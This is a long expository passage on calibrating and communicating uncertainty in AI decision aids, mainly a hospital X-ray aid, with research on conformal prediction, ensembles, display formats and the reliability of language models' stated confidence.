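These results did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four types of network on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. Convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were the best calibrated on all four kinds of image, and recalibration helped less on the X-rays than on the skin photographs. A broad survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still describes overconfidence as the usual fault, but it covers work only up to May 2025. A hospital therefore has to measure a new model's calibration, because it cannot assume that the model is overconfident or even that its confidence figures are wrong in a consistent direction.

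### Ensembles and dropout sampling

Temperature scaling adjusts one network's confidence figures but adds no information about whether its training data included similar cases. An ensemble can provide some of that information. The developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, run each X-ray through all of them, and average the probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods, which treat the weights as uncertain.

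Disagreement between the networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. To measure it, take the entropy of a probability,

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies is the part that they share, which serves as an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder comes from their disagreement.

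| Three networks' outputs | Average | Total | Shared | From disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A physician who sees only the average of 0.70 cannot distinguish an ambiguous X-ray from an unfamiliar one, but the last column can.

Ensembles can also reveal when equally accurate models rely on different features. The three small models weighted the white patch and the scanner's marker differently and disagreed about the patient who had walked to the X-ray room, so an ensemble of them would flag that patient. If all three had learned to rely on the marker, they would have given the same wrong answer and the ensemble would have flagged nobody.

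Dropout sampling produces a similar spread of answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that a network trained this way approximates a Bayesian model. An engineer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same X-ray through the network, say, 50 times, with different units switched off each time. The average of the answers is the prediction, and their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty. This avoids training several networks but requires 50 runs per patient, and all 50 answers come from variations on the same set of weights.

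Researchers disagree about how much these methods add. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging three networks improved calibration on both familiar and changed images, whatever other correction they used. But *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network. The results may conflict partly because the studies used different measures, since one of those comparisons tested how well the confidence figures detected failures, which depends more on discrimination than on calibration.

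### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The hospital chooses this rate, which is called the coverage and might be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version.

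1. Set aside n cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the threshold.

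With 99 cases and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For the patient with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure but not COPD.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct diagnosis. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model or calibrated probabilities. A poor model gets the same coverage, but with larger sets.

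The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the true coverage between 88% and 92%.

The method is of little use in a yes-or-no aid. Its set can contain "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or both, and a set with both is no help. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that an aid could reach 90% coverage by giving a single right answer in 80% of cases, both answers in 10% and a single wrong answer in 10%. Another aid could reach the same coverage by giving both answers in 90% of cases and a single wrong answer in the rest. The guarantee does not distinguish between these aids. It also does not ensure that 90% of the single-answer sets are right, because it covers sets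 of all sizes together.

### Why coverage can fail for a group of patients

The guarantee also averages over patient groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, coverage is exactly 90%. Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for common harmless moles and below it for melanoma. They used a version designed to treat hard cases better, which adds diagnoses in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold.

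No method can guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data. A hospital can instead calculate a separate threshold for each group, but each group needs its own calibration cases. With only 8 cases in a group, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which does not exist, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on US hospital records, with patients grouped by race, gender and insurance status. With one threshold for everyone, overall coverage was 90.8%, but coverage within groups missed the 90% target by an average of 27 percentage points. Calibrating for all the attributes jointly still left an average gap of 20 points and increased the average set from 1.2 answers to 2.8. Their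 method learns which patients have similar patterns of scores and shares calibration data between them. It reduced the gap to 0.8 points with sets averaging 1.1 answers, without using race, gender or insurance status as inputs. The 90% guarantee still applies only to the average, however, so a hospital would need to check coverage for any group it is concerned about.

### When the patients or the scanner change

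Every remedy described so far relies on past labeled cases. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the cases the model is used on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner or start screening healthier patients.

A change in how common the disease is can ruin calibration even if the X-rays look the same. Suppose the aid is calibrated in a hospital where half of the X-rayed patients have pneumonia, and then moves to a clinic where only a fifth do. Among people with the disease, and among people without it, the images are as before. The correction is

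new odds = old odds × (disease odds in the clinic / disease odds in the hospital).

An output of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of disease have fallen by a factor of four, from 1 to 0.25, so the corrected odds are 1 to 1, and the physician should interpret the 0.80 as a probability of 0.50.

Changes in the images are harder to correct because nobody has a formula for them. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under such shifts. More recently, Hekler and colleagues showed that a correction can make calibration worse. They fitted temperatures on ordinary photographs and then tested networks on photographs with fog, blur and other defects. Under the two most severe levels of damage, temperature scaling increased the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.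 EVA had been underconfident on clear photographs, so the correction raised its confidence. But its accuracy fell on the damaged photographs, where its original, lower confidence would have been closer to its accuracy.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including chest X-rays from different hospitals. For single networks, the most effective correction was to add pictures unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration cases. About one for every ten ordinary cases worked well. However, this often worsened calibration on familiar images and tended to do harm in ensembles. The best results came from fine-tuning several networks that other developers had already trained on very large collections, calibrating each one, and then averaging their outputs. Even these ensembles can fail if every member responds to a new scanner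 in the same way. Dropout sampling is at least as vulnerable to this problem, since its answers all come from one network. A 2023 study by Seligmann and colleagues found ensembles more robust to shift than any single Bayesian method.

When the mix of patients changes, conformal prediction loses its guarantee because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In the imagined population of groups A and B, if group B grows from 10% to 40% of patients, coverage drops from 90% to 60%, although nothing about either group has changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how engineers can give more weight to calibration cases from the groups that have become more common. This helps only if the calibration data include enough patients from those groups.

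Real losses of coverage can be much larger. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease. With a target of 90%, coverage was as high as 97% on data like those used for calibration but only 22% to 25% on records from a different hospital population. Two of the models, both simple statistical ones, gave a single answer for at least 99% of the new patients. A user would have taken this as a sign of certainty, but roughly three quarters of those answers were wrong.

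Good coverage in a test does not predict good coverage later. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used business records from around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was between 84% and 99.9% in validation, but later ranged from 12% to 100%. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative.

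The most dependable repair is to recalibrate on local cases. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tumor detector on tissue images from three clinics and found that it missed its coverage target at two others. Recalculating the threshold with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the target coverage. The hospital with the X-ray aid could do the same with recent patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. It would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier replaced the model, because the old temperature and threshold were fitted to the old model's scores.

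## How should a probability or a range be shown to the person deciding?

Recalibration can make a score of 0.15 from the X-ray aid mean that 15 of 100 patients with that score have pneumonia. The physician still has to decide what to do, and that decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When a probability should change the decision

Suppose the physician must either start antibiotics or send the patient home. Treating a patient without pneumonia is a false alarm, and sending home a patient who has it is a miss. If p is the probability of pneumonia, treating costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) on average, and sending the patient home costs p × C(miss). Treatment is the better choice when

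p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, the physician should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. At a reported probability of 0.15, the expected harm is 0.85 from treating and 1.35 from sending the patient home, so the physician should treat. If the correct probability is 0.05, the expected harms are 0.95 and 0.45, and the patient should go home. This error of 0.10 reverses the decision, but a larger error, such as reporting 0.80 instead of 0.60, would not, because both figures are above the threshold.

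An aid that shows a label with its confidence would display the 0.15 probability of pneumonia as "no pneumonia, 85% confidence". That label comes from a cutoff of 0.50, which is right only if missing a case of pneumonia is as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it. A physician who followed the label would send home a patient who should get antibiotics. It is better to show the probability of the disease next to a threshold the hospital has chosen.

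The exact probability matters less when a further test is available. Suppose a CT scan would settle the question and is 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Scanning is the best choice for any probability between about 0.03 and 0.70, so the physician should order the scan whether the true figure is 0.05 or 0.15.

### What a single score leaves out

The National Academies committee describes a model by Endsley and Jones (2012) in which uncertainty enters a decision at four places.

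| Place | Example | Does the 0.15 convey it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The X-ray is blurred or a day old | Not separately |
| Comprehension | The white patch may be pneumonia or fluid | Yes, if the aid is calibrated |
| Projection | The patient may get worse overnight | No |
| Decision | The antibiotic may not work | No |

A model's score mainly reflects uncertainty about how to classify the data. A blurred image may also change the score, so the physician cannot tell from the number whether to take a new X-ray because the image is blurred or order a different test because a patch is ambiguous.

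Uncertainties that the score leaves out can also change the decision. If the antibiotic works in only half of pneumonia cases, treatment prevents only half the harm of a missed case. The treatment threshold then rises from 0.10 to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 0.18, and a score of 0.15 no longer justifies treatment. Improving the X-ray model would not reveal how well the antibiotic works, so the physician has to find that out from another source, such as the hospital's records of which antibiotics still work.

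Showing uncertainty can help people reject bad advice. The committee cites a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people worked with an automated planning agent. Adding uncertainty information to the display raised the rate of correct rejections by 14%, but the rate of correct use by only 2%. Other studies found that how a system presents its confidence affects how long people take to decide. The committee concluded that researchers still need to find the best way to present confidence.

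### Percentages, frequencies and words

The same probability can be shown as a percentage ("15%") or as a frequency ("15 of 100 patients with a score like this had pneumonia"). With the frequency, readers can see which group the figure describes, which they would have to guess from the percentage alone.

Counts also make it easier to combine several figures. Suppose 10% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia, and the aid raises an alarm for 80% of them and for 10% of the others. Many people would conclude that a patient with an alarm has about an 80% chance of pneumonia, because they overlook how rare the disease is. Natural frequencies present the same facts as counts from one group. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have pneumonia and 80 of those get an alarm, as do 90 of the 900 others. So 80 of the 170 patients with an alarm, or 47%, have pneumonia.

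Some evidence suggests that expressing uncertainty as a frequency helps people use AI advice. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, describe a 2024 experiment by Cao, Liu and Huang on skin cancer screening. Users who saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency adjusted their reliance more appropriately and showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what they already believed. The quality of their decisions also depended on their age and familiarity with statistics, so a format that suits one group of staff may not suit another.

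Words such as "high" and "low" are even easier to read. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested them on 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven the label was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

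Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but even a calibrated aid is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high. Their labels were high only for right answers and low only for wrong ones, which is perfect discrimination, and no real model achieves that. The 20 points are therefore better read as what an ideal label could add on such puzzles.

The experiment did not compare words with percentages. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because people interpret numbers differently, noting that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. That disagreement is also an argument against words, since a physician who reads "medium" cannot tell which cutoffs the designer used. A label of "low probability" could cover both 0.05 and 0.15, which fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold of 0.10. A word works best when its boundary is the threshold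 itself, as in "above the hospital's treatment threshold (15%)".

### Ranges that nurses misread

A range can describe an uncertain quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, or doubt about a probability, as in "15%, possibly 5% to 30%". If the physician has to decide at once, the second kind of range makes no difference, because the average loss depends only on the average probability. The range is useful if there is time to find out more. If it spans the threshold, better information could change the decision.

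Rollwagen and colleagues tested the first kind of range on 16 hospital professionals, 12 of whom were ward managers who planned shifts. A prototype predicted demand for care and staff absences over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band, the 95% prediction interval, which should contain the real value 95 times in 100. A third also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with what happened.

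Participants easily found the days when they needed to change the plan. They scored between 0.94 and 0.96 with every version, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed days and wrongly named ones. With the band, however, they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain demand forecast, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain absence forecast. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained the width.

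The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Planners should be less confident when a forecast is uncertain, but these planners had often misread the band, and some who understood it did not see its use. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another would have scheduled extra staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain, which is the intended use of such a band.

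Rollwagen and colleagues recommend simpler displays, such as colored risk levels or a text warning when uncertainty passes a limit. They also recommend including examples of how to read the display and suggesting an action, such as adding a reserve nurse. These proposals are meant to address the errors they saw, but the researchers have not yet tested them. Their study was also small, and they cite earlier work in which users understood prediction intervals without any explanation.

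A dot plot is another option for this task. It divides the forecast into, say, 20 equally likely outcomes and draws a dot for each, so a planner can estimate a chance by counting dots instead of judging the width of a band. Suppose the dots for one shift fall as follows.

| Nurses needed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

If being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many, the threshold rule gives 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20, or 4 dots in 20. The planner should add a nurse as long as more than four dots lie above the planned number. Five dots lie above seven nurses, so the planner adds an eighth, then stops because only two dots lie above eight. A planner following a line through the most likely value would have chosen six or seven. Rollwagen and colleagues tested only bands, so we don't yet know whether ward managers would read dots more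 reliably.

### Prediction sets in human hands

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a conformal prediction set may show more clearly than a single answer that several answers fit the available information, but argues that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". Someone with calibrated probabilities can apply the threshold rule, whereas a set alone does not show how likely each member is. The set can also leave out a diagnosis that should determine the treatment. For example, if the method keeps only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.15, it drops pneumonia at 0.12, even though the physician should treat pneumonia at any probability above 0.10.

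People can still benefit from sets in practice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked each of 450 people to recognize objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often.

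On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the lists of three or with no help. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the lists of three. The sets were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 answers), and their size varied with the model's uncertainty. The benefit was largest when the set contained only one answer. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient method that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%.

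The model alone did better than people given sets on two of the tasks, and on the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time. No group in the experiment saw the model's single best answer with a probability, which is the display most aids already use. The results therefore support sets over longer fixed lists, but not over that display.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared three ways of showing a model's predictions to people labeling images. Each of the 599 participants labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They had either no help, the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Overall accuracy was 41% without help and between 63% and 66% with any of the displays, but results differed greatly between kinds of image.

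The researchers added blur, frost or snow to some of the images, which made them unlike the model's training data. When these altered images were easy for the model, people were right 89.6% of the time if shown its top answer and 79.5% if shown a set of possible answers. On hard altered images, people were right more often with the set.

| Hard altered images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
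|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (about 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (about 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The choice of images explains much of this. The top answer was right for all the easy altered images, so extra labels could only distract people. It was right for 1 of the 20 hard ones, while the sets contained the right label for 18. With the largest sets, people did no better than without help, probably because searching a list of 91 labels is hardly easier than recalling a label from memory. An aid could reasonably show its top answer when the set is small, and a message that it has no useful suggestion when the set is very large.

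Researchers disagree about whether users should be free to ignore the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a large study in which people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could go outside it. They also did better with smaller sets. But Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that the restriction harms anyone who would have chosen a correct answer that the set omits. With 90% coverage, about 10 in 100 sets lack the right diagnosis. If the physician would have found it unaided in 6 of those cases, the restriction causes 6 errors. The paper's method can keep such harm below a limit the user chooses, but this somewhat lowers average accuracy. A binding set is hard to justify for a physician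 who can examine the patient, because the examination may reveal what the model missed.

Sets can also contain answers that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones, and each of those takes up the reader's time.

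### Accuracy on cases like this one

Another way to help the user is to show how often the aid has been right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared four such displays and included a group without AI. In the study, 272 members of the public used a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, to judge whether a person in California earned more than $80,000. Each participant judged 40 people after 10 practice cases and learned after every judgment whether it was right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

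| Shown to the participant | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. They also scored slightly above the 80% the AI would have scored alone. To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's past mistakes. The tree sorted people into subgroups by their characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right in the current person's subgroup.

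*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians and argues for showing accuracy on similar cases. The argument needs some care, because nobody in the experiment was making a medical decision and the AI's ordinary confidence figure did at least as well. Both useful displays showed figures that changed from case to case.

An overall accuracy figure does not show the physician when to rely on the aid. Suppose the X-ray aid gets all of 50 fixed scans right but only 30 of 50 portable ones, and the physician alone would get 70% of either kind right. A physician who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time should always follow it, and would get 80 of the 100 scans right. With a separate figure for each kind of scan, the physician can follow the aid on the fixed scans and use personal judgment on the portable ones, getting 50 + 35 = 85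 right. The separate figures help only because the aid's 60% accuracy on portable scans is below the physician's 70%. If the aid got 75% of them right, the physician should still follow it every time.

But similar cases may be scarce. If the aid was right for 8 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Showing "8 of 10" instead of "80%" at least lets the physician see how little evidence there is. The hospital also has to decide which cases count as similar, and grouping patients by age would hide a problem with portable scans.

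### When the displayed figure is wrong

Behzad and colleagues also tested what happens when the figure for a case misleads. Of the AI's eight wrong predictions, four came with a suitably low figure and four with a high one. When the figure was low, the odds of people following the wrong advice were about 0.6 times as high with either case-level display as with the prediction alone. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence figure, and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy for similar people, as with the prediction alone.

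Gurney and colleagues write that the figure for similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the original results do not support this. In those cases, showing the figure did harm compared with showing no figure. It seemed to do less harm than the confidence figure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People often don't notice when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident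 one recognized the problem.

People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points between the first and second answers with the calibrated AI, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident one. People accepted wrong suggestions more often when the AI was overconfident and rejected right ones more often when it was underconfident.

Warning users that an AI was overconfident or underconfident did not significantly improve their results in a second experiment by Li and colleagues, with another 126 people. During practice, participants also saw after each answer whether it was right. About three quarters now recognized the problem, and people accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's errors, but they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected more of its correct ones. It is better to correct the figures before anyone sees them, because a warning that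 they are too high leaves the user to guess by how much.

A hospital should check the probabilities near its threshold first, because a small error there can reverse a decision. It can take the records of 200 patients to whom the aid gave a probability of about 0.15 and count how many had pneumonia. If the figure is right, about 30 of them should have had it, give or take 10. If only 10 did, the true probability is close to 0.05, and the aid has been prompting physicians to give antibiotics to patients who should have gone home.

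## How can a language model show which of its statements are doubtful?

A hospital can check a probability from the X-ray aid against its records because the aid makes one claim about each patient. A language model asked about the same patient might write: "The shadow in the left lower lung suggests pneumonia. The patient is allergic to penicillin, so amoxicillin is unsuitable. Doxycycline, 100 mg twice a day, is a common alternative." That answer contains at least five claims, about the image, the diagnosis, the allergy, the drug and the dose. All five sound equally certain, and the physician has time to check perhaps one or two.

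### One answer, many claims

A single confidence figure for a whole answer does not show whether the doubt is spread across its claims or concentrated in one. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An answer with nine claims at 99% and one at 66% has about the same chance. The reader would have to check every claim in the first answer, but confirming the one weak claim in the second would raise the chance that everything is right to 0.91.

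Scoring each claim separately can miss conflicts between claims. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark the doubtful parts of long answers as they read. People marked words, sentences and whole passages, as well as conflicts between sentences. One reader noticed that an answer said an object was observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. Each date might look fine alone.

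### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it did write gives the probability of the whole text:

P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n),

where each probability depends on the tokens before it. Longer answers get smaller products, so engineers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

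A statement may have a low probability only because the model could word the same claim in other ways. Suppose a model asked for a diagnosis would write "heart failure" with probability 0.50, "cardiac failure" with probability 0.40 and "pneumonia" with probability 0.10. The first two terms mean the same thing, so the model gives that diagnosis a total probability of 0.90, but the text "heart failure" scores only 0.50. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

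A second method turns any short answer into a true-or-false question. The engineer gives the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

confidence = p(true) / [p(true) + p(false)].

With 0.56 for "true" and 0.14 for "false", the confidence is 0.80.

The third method is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works even when the supplier does not disclose token probabilities.

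The fourth is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one such measure, first groups answers that mean the same thing. In the example, the entropy of the three wordings is 1.36 bits, but the entropy of the two diagnoses is 0.47 bits. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it in every answer.

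The evidence on which method works best varies by model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured discrimination as an AUC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In four models that answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, confidence stated in words 0.53 to 0.65, and confidence stated as a number 0.51 to 0.68. One model, Gemma 4 31B, rated more than 98% of its answers on one test at 100 out of 100, so the rating could not separate the right answers among them from the wrong ones.

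Token probabilities lost their advantage over stated confidence in models that reason in writing before they answer. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better. Kumaran attributes this to uncertainty being spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so that the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

Comparing a model's repeated answers is not clearly better than using its hedging phrases to identify doubtful statements. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the hedging phrases that models used with a token-based measure and with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's phrases separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, by 5.6 percentage points of AUC. On a set of school mathematics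 problems, the phrases did worse than chance.

### Stated confidence and readiness to answer

Kumaran also tested what a model's stated confidence measures, using eight models and four sets of questions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. It then received its answer again and either submitted it to an imaginary user or replied "I don't know."

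The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would submit an answer than whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, questions, instructions and rating format, the average difference in AUC was 0.16. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference of this kind.

That gap could have a harmless cause. If a model submitted every answer it had rated above 70, its ratings would predict submission perfectly, even if they measured only the evidence for each answer. To test this, Kumaran took the ratings in words from the four models without written reasoning and removed whatever the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted submission, with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance level, with a median of 0.49. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier that read the network's activations just after the answer predicted the later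 decision with an AUC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

A physician who reads "90% confident" in a model's answer should therefore not assume that nine in ten such answers are right. The rating is closer to a sign that the model would give this answer rather than decline. It still carries some information, because every model declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The hospital could record how often answers rated 90% turn out to be right and display that figure instead. That would correct the calibration, but it would not help the physician tell right answers from wrong ones with the same rating.

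The removal test is less convincing for models that reason in writing, because token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence in those models. The basic gap still appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of these models and question sets.

### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they decline when they should. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which asks for facts without letting the model search or read documents, and which leaves out questions that are easy for leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

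wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, 4% each, on the current version of the test, launched in October 2026. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%.

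The rate can be very different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, about 12% of its answers are wrong. The table compares it with an invented model that answers far fewer questions correctly and declines far more.

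| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

A definite answer from either model has the same 13% risk of being wrong. The cautious model's low rate of wrong answers on questions it can't answer correctly is an advantage, but the model achieves this by leaving many more questions unanswered.

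Knowing more facts and declining to answer at the right time are separate abilities. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in April, the model had the highest accuracy the company had recorded but did worse than other leading models on hallucination. A high accuracy ranking is therefore no evidence that a model seldom guesses. This applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks second for accuracy according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test allows no documents, so its rates may not hold for a hospital aid that looks up the patient's record before it answers.

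### What readers infer from fluent text

Most users see none of these figures and have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. In two experiments, 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

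The first experiment used the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities (for the trivia, with the true-or-false method) and compared it with the readers' estimates.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of the readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

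The models' token probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors, but this information did not reach the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose questions to cover every confidence level about equally, so the exact scores may differ for an ordinary mix of questions.

The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers' estimates rose as the opening words went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure", and they also rose with length. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations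 and 0.57 with bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default explanations sound too certain. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. After writing an answer, a model may also produce text that makes that answer look likely. The experiments did not test either idea.

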